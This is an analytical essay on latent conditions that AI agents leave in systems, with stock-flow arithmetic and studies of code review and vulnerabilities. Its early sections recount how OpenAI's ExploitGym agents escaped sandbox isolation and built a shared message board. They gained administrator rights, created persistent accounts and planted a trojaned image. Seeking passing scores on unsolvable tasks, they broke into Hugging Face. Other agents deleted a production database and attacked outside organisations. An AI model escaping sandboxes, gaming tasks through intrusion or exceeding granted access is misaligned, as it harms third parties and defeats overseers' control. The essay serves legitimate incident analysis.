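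OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without a direct internet connection. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from a shared internal service, gave many of them the same credential for it, and allowed the service itself to reach the internet. Only this service therefore separated each sandbox from the internet and from the other sandboxes.

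The tasks were another latent condition. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI had also trained the model mainly responsible for the attack to be highly persistent, and ran the evaluation without the safeguards that protect its public products.

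The trouble started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note in the shared service asking other agents for it. More notes followed until agents were using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through it, and at about that time an OpenAI team saw both the notes and some of the forbidden access. A month later agents gained administrator rights over the service and created a user account that would persist after their own runs ended.

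On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. By late on 4 July the agents were so active that the service went down. This overload was a slow active failure, like log files filling a disk, while the notes and the extra account were latent conditions.

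OpenAI responded more strongly to the outage. On 5 and 6 July it took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the service and built a new message board.

This resembles what Reason called tokenism. OpenAI repaired the particular flaws that agents had used but left the underlying weakness in place, an internet-connected service that supposedly isolated agents shared. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act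 on several warnings.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were looking for a way to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. They found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet, combined them with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on 41 of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

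OpenAI calls the causes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But all three had been present for weeks, and Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July. With that many runs, even a combination that almost never arises in a single run is likely to arise in some, so its rarity per run is a poor guide to how long such a system will go without an accident.

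Hugging Face's own defences caught the intrusion first, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence that the intruder had been its own agents. An attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, had triggered the alert.

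| | PocketOS | Anthropic's evaluations | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions already present | Token with excessive power; instant deletion; backups that the same request could delete | Open internet connection; a prompt that denied it; weak security at the victims | Shared service with internet access; unsolvable tasks; exposed credentials and unknown software flaws |
| Agents' acts | Deleted the database and backups | Broke into three organisations; published malicious code | Left notes and an account; brought down the service; broke into Hugging Face |
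| Trigger | An ordinary task for an agent that could read the token | Mostly a simulated target out of reach | Tasks that very persistent agents could not solve |
| Defences that failed or were missing | Written rules; a 48-hour delay that covered only the website | Check of the connection; live monitoring | Network limits; alerts that led nobody to stop the runs in time |
| Defences that held, at least in part | Railway's recovery of the data | PyPI's automatic removal; one model's late stop | Hugging Face's detection; OpenAI's alert of 19 July |

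People created most of the conditions in the table, and the agents mainly contributed the active failures, as pilots and ships' crews do in Reason's accidents. The notes and the account in OpenAI's service are exceptions, because agents left them for other agents to use.

### Harm from an agent's earlier work

OpenAI's report contains a clearer case of something agents left behind causing harm later. During the July attacks, agents left material in a part of the shared service's storage that anyone in the environment could read, and this material gave administrator access to the service. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found it and used it to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a different model and had played no part in leaving the material there. From the shared service, they then took control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud and created public entry points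 that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

All four sorting questions have an answer here. Leaving the material did no harm by itself. The weakness was that any later agent could pick it up. This impaired the defence that limited who could act as administrator, and the trigger was another agent finding the material. The entry points were in turn a latent condition, which an outsider could trigger by finding them.

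Another of the agents' acts created a latent condition that apparently was never triggered. From 9 July, an agent worked to replace a trusted software image in the shared service with one of its own, and succeeded. An image is a ready-made package from which the infrastructure starts a new machine, so any test machine started from this one would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Because the agent acted deliberately, the image was more like a trap than like the Herald's short-handed crew, but it was just as harmless as long as no machine loaded it.

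Both examples come from agents that were attacking a system. Wang and colleagues report one from an ordinary product, Lovable, whose agent builds web applications for its users. The agent wrote a guard, the code that decides who may enter an application, with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No step in building or publishing the applications caught the error. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

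On that description, half of the fault should have been obvious immediately, because the applications would have turned away their own users. The other half would have shown only when an unauthorized person visited. Wang and colleagues classify the case as a failure that goes undetected, a category that covers both active failures nobody has noticed and weaknesses that have not yet had any effect. The number of applications also shows how an agent can produce many instances of one error. The same generator made the error repeatedly, so the owner of one application could repair it and leave more than 160 others open.

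Earlier agents may also have left a weakness in the model itself. OpenAI trained the model that drove the Hugging Face attack during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and the internet through the shared service. Its reviews found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent over one of the training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later. If it did, clearing the message board in July could not have removed the weakness, because the behaviour was already part of the model, which OpenAI was about to run in thousands of copies.

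### Two larger collections

Wang and colleagues assembled their 695 incidents from two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which held 3,754 records between them in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They checked each one against its linked reports and discarded 135 that did not concern a real agent, 52 in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

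They also checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, and 23 met the criteria. If the sample is typical, the two repositories contain about 230 more incidents that meet the criteria. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omission affects the counts more than the classification.

Their broad definition of an agent covers Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the Alexa speaker and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the incidents, the user was involved at each step. In the remaining 242, the agent had high autonomy, meaning that it led the work and people delegated, approved or watched. Only these are comparable to the database and Hugging Face cases.

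The study sorts incidents into twelve kinds of breakdown, and one incident can belong to several. Of the 242 incidents, 91 involved an agent going beyond what the user had asked. In 54, people saw the problem but had no real chance to stop the action. An error went unnoticed in 38, and in 28 an agent carried authority granted for one purpose into other activities. That last group comes closest to a latent condition, since the old permission is a weakness before anyone misuses it. But the categories describe what went wrong between people and agents, not how long a weakness had existed, so the ratio of active failures to latent conditions can't be calculated from these counts. Wang and colleagues also warn that the figures cover documented incidents and do not show how common each breakdown is in use.

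*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, by Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), covers the software that agents run on. The team collected closed problem reports and accepted code fixes from 40 widely used open-source projects for building or running agents. A keyword search produced about 24,000 entries, which exclusion rules and a final filter by GPT-4.1 reduced to 13,602. The team then read a random sample of 385 by hand, keeping the proportions of the different kinds of project, and identified 34 types of fault. Of the 145 developers they asked, 83.8% said these types covered the faults they had met.

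Two root causes account for about half of the sample. Mismatched data formats (28.0%) typically arise when a model's output does not have the form that the receiving program expects. Dependency drift (21.9%) occurs when outside software that a project relies on changes but the project does not. Both resemble latent conditions, because the code can work for months until an unusual output or a new package version arrives. Shah and colleagues also found that weak error handling and sparse logs often hide a fault's origin.

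These faults are mostly conditions that an agent inherits. They provide little evidence about the weaknesses that agents create, because the study sorted faults by type, symptom and cause without examining whether a person or an agent had written the code.

### What incident records leave out

A latent condition seldom enters an incident record until something triggers it. Wang and colleagues excluded cases without actual failure or harm, which makes sense for a study of failures but removes the reports in which somebody found a weakness in time. It is unknown how many of the 52 were of that kind. Many more weaknesses never reach a repository, since journalists rarely write about, for example, a time limit that has not caused trouble.

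Some invented figures show how large the distortion could be. Suppose that a company's agents make ten changes in January that do harm at once and forty that leave a latent condition, and that each latent condition has a 1% chance per month of meeting its trigger. After a year, the expected number of triggered conditions is 40 × (1 − 0.99¹²), or about 4.5. The company's records then contain ten active failures and four or five accidents with older causes, but not the 35 or so latent conditions still in the system. Active failures make up about two thirds of the recorded incidents, although they were a fifth of the agents' faulty changes.

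The distortion is worse for recent work, because its weaknesses have had less time to meet a trigger. The incidents Wang and colleagues study date from 2016 to 2026, and most of those involving high autonomy are from the later years. Even a complete record of today's accidents would mainly show the immediate harm caused by today's agents, along with the lingering effects of mistakes made by people and systems in the past.

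A late accident can also be recorded under the wrong cause, as could easily have happened with the online shop's invoices. Wang and colleagues note that neither repository records how many actions lay between the last human input and the harm. A repository would also need to record when the weakness arose and who or what introduced it, which an investigator can learn only by tracing the system's history.

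Reason noticed that deep investigation biases a record towards latent factors. The table of three incidents is full of them partly because engineers spent weeks investigating two of the cases. A news report on the same events might have mentioned only the break-ins. The proportion of latent conditions in a collection therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly each incident was investigated. Even the best investigations look mostly at weaknesses connected to the accident. OpenAI's discovery of the replaced image is an exception, and investigators found it because they were already searching the same service.

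Some collections can include cases that caused no damage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the agents of leading AI companies, such as defying a user's wishes, escaping from a test environment or fabricating results. A well-meant change that happens to weaken a defence would still not count as misbehaviour, because the agent did what its user wanted.

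The OECD's monitor of AI events has a category for hazards, which could in principle include latent conditions that have not yet caused harm. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), traces the break-ins to the misconfigured test environments. Those environments would have fitted the hazard category before April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew there was anything to report.

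Anthropic avoided one of these biases by reading through old transcripts without waiting for victims to complain, and so found break-ins that the victims had missed. But its review still looked only for things that models had already done. The open connection came to light because some runs had used it, and such a review would have missed an equally open connection that no model had yet tried.

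## How could latent conditions build up faster than they are found?

The invented company whose agents left forty latent conditions behind in January could only get rid of them by waiting for their triggers. Real organisations also find and repair weaknesses through reviews, audits or somebody noticing something odd. Latent conditions build up when new ones arrive faster than people remove them, and simple arithmetic shows how this could happen without anyone noticing.

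### A stock with two flows

The weekly inflow into the stock of latent conditions is the number of changes, n, times the share of changes that leave one, p. The weekly outflow is the finding rate, f, times the stock, S, because the same amount of searching finds more when there is more to find. This gives:

S next week = S + n × p − f × S

The stock stops changing when the two flows are equal. Setting n × p equal to f × S gives the steady state:

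S = (n × p) ÷ f

Suppose that agents and people make 100 changes a week, that 2% of these leave a latent condition, and that reviewers find and remove 5% of the latent conditions in the system each week. These numbers are invented, and the real ones have to be measured. Two new conditions enter the system every week, and the total settles at 40, because reviewers then remove two a week. Each condition stays in the system for 20 weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.05).

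The steady state is zero only if no change ever leaves a latent condition, however good the reviewers are. The physician Richard Cook similarly argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain a changing mixture of latent failures, and that cost is the main thing that stops people from eradicating them. A stock of 40 is therefore not a sign of negligence. The size of the stock and whether it is growing or shrinking are what matter.

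### Three times as many changes

Now suppose the company gives its agents more work, so that the number of changes rises to 300 a week while the other two numbers stay the same. Six conditions arrive each week, and the stock rises toward a steady state of 120. The rise is slow because the gap between the stock and its steady state shrinks by only 5% a week. After t weeks the stock is 120 − 80 × 0.95ᵗ, which is about 55 after four weeks and 114 after a year.

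A manager who reviews the change after a month would see that output has tripled. Reviewers would be removing 2.7 conditions a week, up from 2, which might look like an improvement. Nobody can see that the stock has grown by 15 and will grow by another 65. How long this calm period lasts depends only on the finding rate. At 5% a week, the stock gets halfway to its new level in about 14 weeks, but at 1% it would take 69.

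To hold the stock at 40 with 300 changes a week, the company would have to cut the share of changes that leave a condition by two-thirds, from 2% to 0.67%, or triple the finding rate, from 5% to 15%. Smaller improvements in both could also be enough.

### When reviewers run out of time

So far, the stock has always settled because the outflow grew with it. But reviewers have limited hours. If they can remove at most four conditions a week, they reach that limit when the stock passes 80, after about 14 weeks. From then on, six conditions arrive and four leave each week, so the stock grows by two a week without limit. Reviewers remove four a week whether the stock is 90 or 900, so their log shows a steady pace of work and no sign of the growth.

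Reviewers could also have less time to search for latent conditions because they have so many new changes to review. If this halves the finding rate to 2.5%, the steady-state stock doubles to 240. The table shows the stock in each case.

| Week | 100 changes a week | 300 changes | 300 changes, at most 4 removals | 300 changes, finding rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 55 | 55 | 59 |
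| 14 | 40 | 81 | 81 | 100 |
| 26 | 40 | 99 | 105 | 136 |
| 52 | 40 | 114 | 157 | 186 |
| 104 | 40 | 120 | 261 | 226 |
| Settles at | 40 | 120 | Never | 240 |

Even someone who could count the stock of latent conditions could barely tell the three cases with 300 changes apart after four weeks, but after two years the stock in one is more than twice that in another.

The limit also rules out one of the two remedies, because finding 15% of a stock of 40 each week would mean removing six conditions, which is more than these reviewers can manage. If the company went back to 100 changes a week after a year, reviewers could reduce the stock by only two a week and would need about 39 weeks to get it back to 80.

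### Review before a change goes live

The model has treated the 2% share as fixed. But many organisations review changes before they take effect, and the share then depends on how many changes the reviewers have time to read. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for this, which it calls "a model, not a measurement". An agent bases each change on several pieces of knowledge about the system, some of which may be out of date. Reviewers catch a portion of the changes based on outdated knowledge that they read (80% in the paper's example), and all those they don't have time to read get through.

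Suppose reviewers in the invented company can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the faulty ones. If 2% of the changes they read are faulty and still get through, 10% must have been faulty to begin with. When agents make 300 changes a week, the 100 that are reviewed still add two latent conditions, but the 200 that nobody reviews add twenty. That makes 22 new latent conditions a week, eleven times as many as before, although the number of changes has only tripled and the agents are no more careless. If 5% of the stock is found each week, it would grow toward 440.

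Some faulty changes are also harder to catch than others. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates a team of eight developers whose reviewers work through a single queue. In that simulation, reviewers miss more defects when a change is large, or when AI wrote it and it "looks clean". In *Queue & AI* (2026), errors that escape review come back as rework and lengthen the review queue. Both effects would raise the inflow further, but the simulations assume them, so they only show what follows if the assumptions are right.

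*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output in fields where errors have severe consequences, considers what happens if the review load keeps growing. If the load grows by a constant percentage while review capacity grows by a constant amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity. Suppose, for simplicity, that capacity is fixed at four times today's load and the load doubles every six months. The load reaches capacity after a year. Doubling the number of reviewers delays this by six months, while halving the growth rate delays it by a year. Hiring reviewers is still worthwhile, as the paper says, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

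### Overload that makes people slower

Overloaded reviewers may also slow down instead of continuing to work at their maximum rate. Rudolph and Repenning (2002) modelled this kind of slowdown in *Disaster Dynamics*, after studying accidents such as the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Their model tracks the number of unresolved interruptions, which are unexpected events that people must stop their work to deal with. A few unresolved interruptions make people work faster. Beyond a certain number, stress slows people down, so interruptions accumulate and cause more stress.

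The result is a tipping point, and Rudolph and Repenning write that "until the tipping point is reached, things look fine". They started with a crew that was keeping up and increased the rate of interruptions for one minute. The crew recovered from a 100% increase but collapsed after a 120% increase, even though interruptions had returned to the normal rate. A crew with plenty of spare capacity can absorb a larger shock, and extra staff can move the tipping point further away, but Rudolph and Repenning think it unlikely that anything removes it.

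A crew knows about its interruptions, and the model assumes that people discover their errors at once. It therefore describes a queue of changes waiting for review better than it describes a hidden stock of latent conditions. The queue still affects the hidden stock, because a reviewer who falls behind lets more latent conditions through.

The inverted U-shape that the model depends on, known as the Yerkes–Dodson law, is also disputed. It comes from experiments that gave mice electric shocks of different strengths. Rudolph and Repenning defend its use for crews that have minutes or hours to respond, but acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to support it. Since a review queue builds up over weeks, a sudden collapse seems less likely there than in a cockpit. A gradual decline in review quality would be enough to raise the inflow of latent conditions.

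### Why accidents can rise faster than the stock

Reason left open how the likelihood of an accident rises with the stock of latent conditions. If each condition can cause an accident by itself when its trigger occurs, three times the stock means three times the accidents. But in Reason's organisational accidents, several causes have to combine. For example, the online shop sent out wrong invoices because the agent had changed both the time limit and the runbook.

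If an accident needs two conditions to meet, the relevant count is the number of possible pairs, S × (S − 1) ÷ 2. A stock of 40 conditions contains 780 pairs, and a stock of 120 contains 7,140, more than nine times as many. For accidents that need three conditions, the number of combinations rises about 28-fold, from 9,880 to 280,840.

Suppose each pair has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident in any given month. The company then has about one such accident a year when the stock is 40, and between eight and nine a year when it is 120. But in the first month after the number of changes triples, the chance of no accident is still roughly 90%, compared with 92% before the increase. The chance of no accident in the first three months is also better than even, so the manager can learn very little from a clean record over that quarter.

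Most of these pairs will be harmless, since a weak password in one office can hardly combine with a mislabelled drawer in another. If the additional changes go into separate systems, the number of accidents may rise no faster than the number of conditions. Three unconnected systems with 40 conditions each contain 2,340 pairs, three times as many as one such system. The ninefold increase occurs only if all 120 conditions are in one system where any two can combine. Agents with access to many parts of an organisation may bring it closer to being such a system, particularly if they connect systems that people had kept apart.

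### What managers notice

The tripled output is obvious in the first week, while the additional accidents may come a year later. Reason thought production had an advantage over safety because feedback about production is quicker and clearer. Most organisations learn about safety mainly from reports of accidents and injuries, which Reason considered too little and too late for prevention, because the events have already happened. Information about the weaknesses behind those events was rarely available. He cites a 1983 study by Kjellén that compared safe and unsafe companies that were alike in other respects. The two groups differed most in top managers' concern for safety, and next in the quality of their safety information systems.

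*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how the same imbalance reduces prevention, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications. People under pressure to produce more first work harder, then take time from maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises immediately, but the damage appears only after what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". More breakdowns then need repair, which leaves even less time for prevention.

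Managers can easily mistake skipped improvement work for extra effort. In one of the article's examples, a manager pressures staff to do six more hours of productive work per person each week. They find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping improvement work. The manager sees the equivalent of six extra hours and concludes that effort has risen three times as much as it has. Replacing the workers with agents would not change this much, because the time for finding latent conditions would still be the easiest to cut, and cutting it would still look like a gain in productivity.

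Reversing the decline costs money before it saves any. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it was spending 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the leading companies, while its equipment was running 10 to 15% less of the time. Plants that then expanded planned maintenance cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months, and an organisation that judged such a programme at that point would probably cancel it. Pump failures at the refinery fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, although the programme started only in 1994, so some of the improvement may be older.

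### Evidence from software vulnerabilities

Security vulnerabilities in software are a good test of the model because they are latent conditions with a recorded history. A vulnerability does no harm until an attacker uses it, and the project's version history shows who changed which line and when. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 fixed vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. It estimates when each one arose by tracing the lines around the fix back to earlier changes. In 1,171 cases with a known origin, this method was often wrong by years for a single vulnerability, but it overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

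Vulnerabilities lasted 1,501 days on average, or about four years. The average was 758 days for Chromium and 3,169 for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, as they would in the stock model with a steady inflow and a constant finding rate. An average of 1,501 days corresponds to a finding rate of about 0.47% a week, less than a tenth of the 5% in the invented company. At that rate, with 100 changes a week, the stock would settle at about 430 latent conditions. If the number of changes tripled, the stock would rise by less than 4% in the first four weeks and take nearly three years to get halfway to its new level.

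Even 0.47% may be too high, because the data include only the vulnerabilities that somebody found. The calculation also assumes that developers added vulnerabilities at a steady rate. If they added more each year, the ones people found would be younger on average, and the true finding rate would also be lower than 0.47%.

The average age of fixed vulnerabilities rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely reason is that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least about as fast as they were fixing them. If developers had been adding few new vulnerabilities and mostly clearing up old ones, they argue, the shape of the age distribution would have changed over time, but it stayed exponential.

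They also examined whether better tools had helped. From around 2016, open-source projects made wide use of fuzzing, in which a program feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. In Linux, this had no noticeable effect on the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities, the kind fuzzing is best at finding. One researcher reported a batch of vulnerabilities in the Linux code for USB devices in 2017 and another batch in the same code in 2019. Fuzzing did find thousands of other bugs, but most never received an official vulnerability number and so are missing from the data. It may well have reduced the number of bugs without shortening the recorded lifetimes.

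The number of latent vulnerabilities does not grow in every project. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system and nine years in Firefox, and concluded that both became less vulnerable. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. If so, the improvement must have come mainly from developers removing old vulnerabilities faster than they added new ones. This fits Alexopoulos and colleagues' finding that vulnerability lifetimes in Firefox were stable or slightly falling.

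### When the assumptions fail

The arithmetic assumes that all latent conditions are equally serious. If they are not, harm may not grow in step with the stock. Suppose that one condition in twenty is serious, and that reviewers can recognise the serious ones and find 15% of them a week. With 300 changes a week, the total stock would still rise to about 116, but it would contain only two serious conditions, the same number as before. Recognising the serious ones is difficult, however, because, as Cook notes, it is hard to see beforehand how a particular flaw might contribute to an accident.

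Triggers are not random either. Month-end can trigger many weaknesses on the same night, so accidents come in clusters with longer quiet periods in between, though their average number over several years may stay the same. Attackers look for weaknesses deliberately. When an agent repeats one error in many places, as with the faulty access guard in more than 170 Lovable applications, an attacker who has found it once can use it everywhere. That makes the number of accidents harder to predict, but it doesn't affect the size of the stock of latent conditions.

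Of these results, the steady state depends most on its assumption, which is that reviewers can eventually find every condition. If a tenth of new conditions escape every method reviewers use, then 300 changes a week leave 0.6 permanent conditions a week, or about 31 a year, and the total keeps growing even if reviewers have unlimited time. Repairs can have a similar effect, since every repair is itself a change. The effect is negligible if a repair has a 2% chance of leaving a new condition, but Cook argues that remedies introduced after an accident usually make a system more complex and so increase the number of possible latent failures.

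The finding rate can also rise. An organisation alarmed by its first accidents may search harder, and if it raised the rate from 5% to 10%, the stock would settle at 60 instead of 120. It could also use agents to search, so that the technology that increased the inflow would also increase the outflow. But accidents are a poor signal for when to start searching harder, because the stock has been growing for months by the time they become frequent. Cook adds that severe accidents are so rare that an organisation may change its system several times before one happens, which makes it hard to tell which change was responsible.

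## What has been measured about the hazards AI work leaves behind?

More latent conditions can enter a system because there are more changes or because a larger share of changes leave a weakness behind. Researchers have mostly measured these two causes separately, and mostly in software. There is good evidence that the number of changes has risen. It is much less settled whether a change written by an AI agent carries more weaknesses than one written by a person, partly because the answer depends on how researchers count.

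### More changes

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer publicly asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests opened by the average active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose 3.1-fold because more people were also opening them. The median size of a change grew from 35 lines to 61.

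The developers used Cursor at first and then mainly Claude Code. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, but the logs do not record which model a developer was using.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who had taken up AI with coworkers in the same month, and their preferred estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. Other methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging the tools' value, but less for estimating the stock of latent conditions, which depends on how many changes people and agents make, whatever the reason.

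Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted GitHub Copilot, Claude or Codex with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Their main measure was commits, the sets of changes developers save as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The increases were smaller for projects (50%) and for releases (30%), the packaged versions that reach users. The researchers attribute this to the human work of reviewing and releasing, which had not sped up as much.

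The increase in the inflow is probably between 30% and 180%. The 180% rise in commits is probably too high an estimate, because a weakness in code that nobody releases cannot harm the people who use the software. The 30% rise in releases is too low, because each release now contains about twice as many commits as before. The study also leaves out software that companies write only for themselves, such as the online shop's copying job, where a change can take effect without any release.

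In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories (project archives) for traces of AI agents. The commits they could attribute to agents rose from about 75,000 a month in December 2024 to more than 320,000. Some of the rise came from growth in the collection they searched, and many agents leave no trace. Searching by account name alone found only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits that several methods found together. These counts do not show how many of the commits replaced work that a person would otherwise have done.

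### Thinner review

At the company with the target, the number of people reviewing changes grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

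*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same decline across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers there now write roughly half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention, although the rate can also fall when changes get longer and more repetitive.

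He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments. The decline in review therefore seems to have affected everyone's work, not AI-written changes in particular. Human-written changes may be leaving more latent conditions than they used to, because fewer people read them. A study that compares AI-written with human-written changes inside the same company would miss any such increase, since both now get less review.

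### What a flat revert rate can show

None of this appeared in the company's ordinary quality figures. The share of pull requests that reviewers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also declined slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they call these figures "short-horizon proxies" that miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

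A change is reverted when somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best repair. Active failures often meet all of these conditions. If a website stops loading minutes after a new version goes out, the engineers undo the new version. A latent condition gives nobody a reason to look for a problem. The shop's six-hour time limit would have counted as a success in revert figures, because the manager accepted it and the job stopped failing. Even after the wrong invoices, staff would more likely have written a new setting than reverted a three-week-old change that other changes might by then depend on.

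Software vulnerabilities last four years on average before developers fix them. At that pace, developers fix fewer than 1% of vulnerabilities within 14 days of creating them, and about 22% within a year. If a company's developers started introducing twice as many, a two-week count of bug fixes would barely change.

Growth in the number of changes also makes a revert rate look better than it is, as He and colleagues point out. Suppose that developers revert 2% of all changes, always a year after merging them, and that the monthly number of changes triples during that year. The reverts then make up only 0.67% of the current month's changes, though the work is no better. At this company, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but the total number of changes rose faster.

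### Faults that a scanner can see

A more direct approach is to search AI-written code for known kinds of fault. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits labelled as coming from GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 public projects. They ran static analysis, which examines code without executing it, on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted a fault as introduced if it was present only afterwards and lay on a line that the commit had changed. Then they checked whether each introduced fault was still in the latest version of the project.

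They found 484,366 such faults in 9.1% of the commits. The share of commits with at least one ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though the tools may have had different kinds of work. Most of the faults (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain. Many of these will never cause harm. But the most common is broad exception handling, where a program catches every kind of error, sometimes without reporting any. When something else goes wrong, the failure may then go unnoticed.

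The remaining faults fit the definition of a latent condition better. One type is a reference to a nonexistent variable, which has no effect until the program reaches that line. In one project, such a reference stayed in the code for 42 days before the maintainer removed it. Another type is a command that an attacker could hijack if outside input ever reached it. Liu and colleagues note that their security category includes both weaknesses that an attacker could exploit immediately and weaknesses that become dangerous only after later changes, and they do not count the two separately.

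Correctness faults appeared in 1,650 commits and security faults in 5,142, so between 1.7% and 2.2% of the commits introduced at least one of the two. The similarity to the 2% in the invented company means little. When two members of the team checked a sample by hand, about 14% of the reported faults were false alarms, and static analysis misses many weaknesses.

Agents also remove faults. In this collection, they fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 security faults for each one they fixed.

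Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the faults they could follow were still present in the latest version. The share hardly depended on age: 21.3% of faults less than three months old remained, and 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If every fault had the same chance of removal each week, almost none of the oldest would be left. The comparison is rough because the age groups come from different projects and tools. Still, it looks as though developers remove most faults early, perhaps often just by rewriting the file, and then leave the rest alone. This pattern is closer to the case in which some latent conditions escape every method of search than to the simple stock model, which assumes a constant finding rate.

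Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones because developers often use AI without recording it, so there was no reliable way to identify purely human work. Their study therefore shows that AI-written code contains faults that last, but not whether it contains more of them than human code.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) summarises an earlier study led by He, which compared 807 GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor. Development sped up only temporarily, while code complexity and the number of static analysis warnings rose and stayed high. This result does not separate the effect of worse code from the effect of more code, since a project that produces more code will collect more warnings even if each change is as clean as before.

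### Do agents' lines need more repair?

Xia and Miller compared agent and human code by following every line added to 182 public projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted each line, and why. Lines from agents such as Claude Code needed about as much maintenance overall as human lines in the same projects, but 46% more corrective maintenance, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts. Agents' commits also introduced more security weaknesses and more outside packages with known vulnerabilities. A project's rate of corrective maintenance also tended to be higher in months after its share of agent code had risen.

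The results varied widely between projects. Maintenance burden from agent code was about 6% higher on average for each additional ten percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. This is consistent with review keeping latent conditions out, but projects that skip review may have other weaknesses too. Xia and Miller found that poorer testing was also associated with a higher burden, though the association was not statistically significant.

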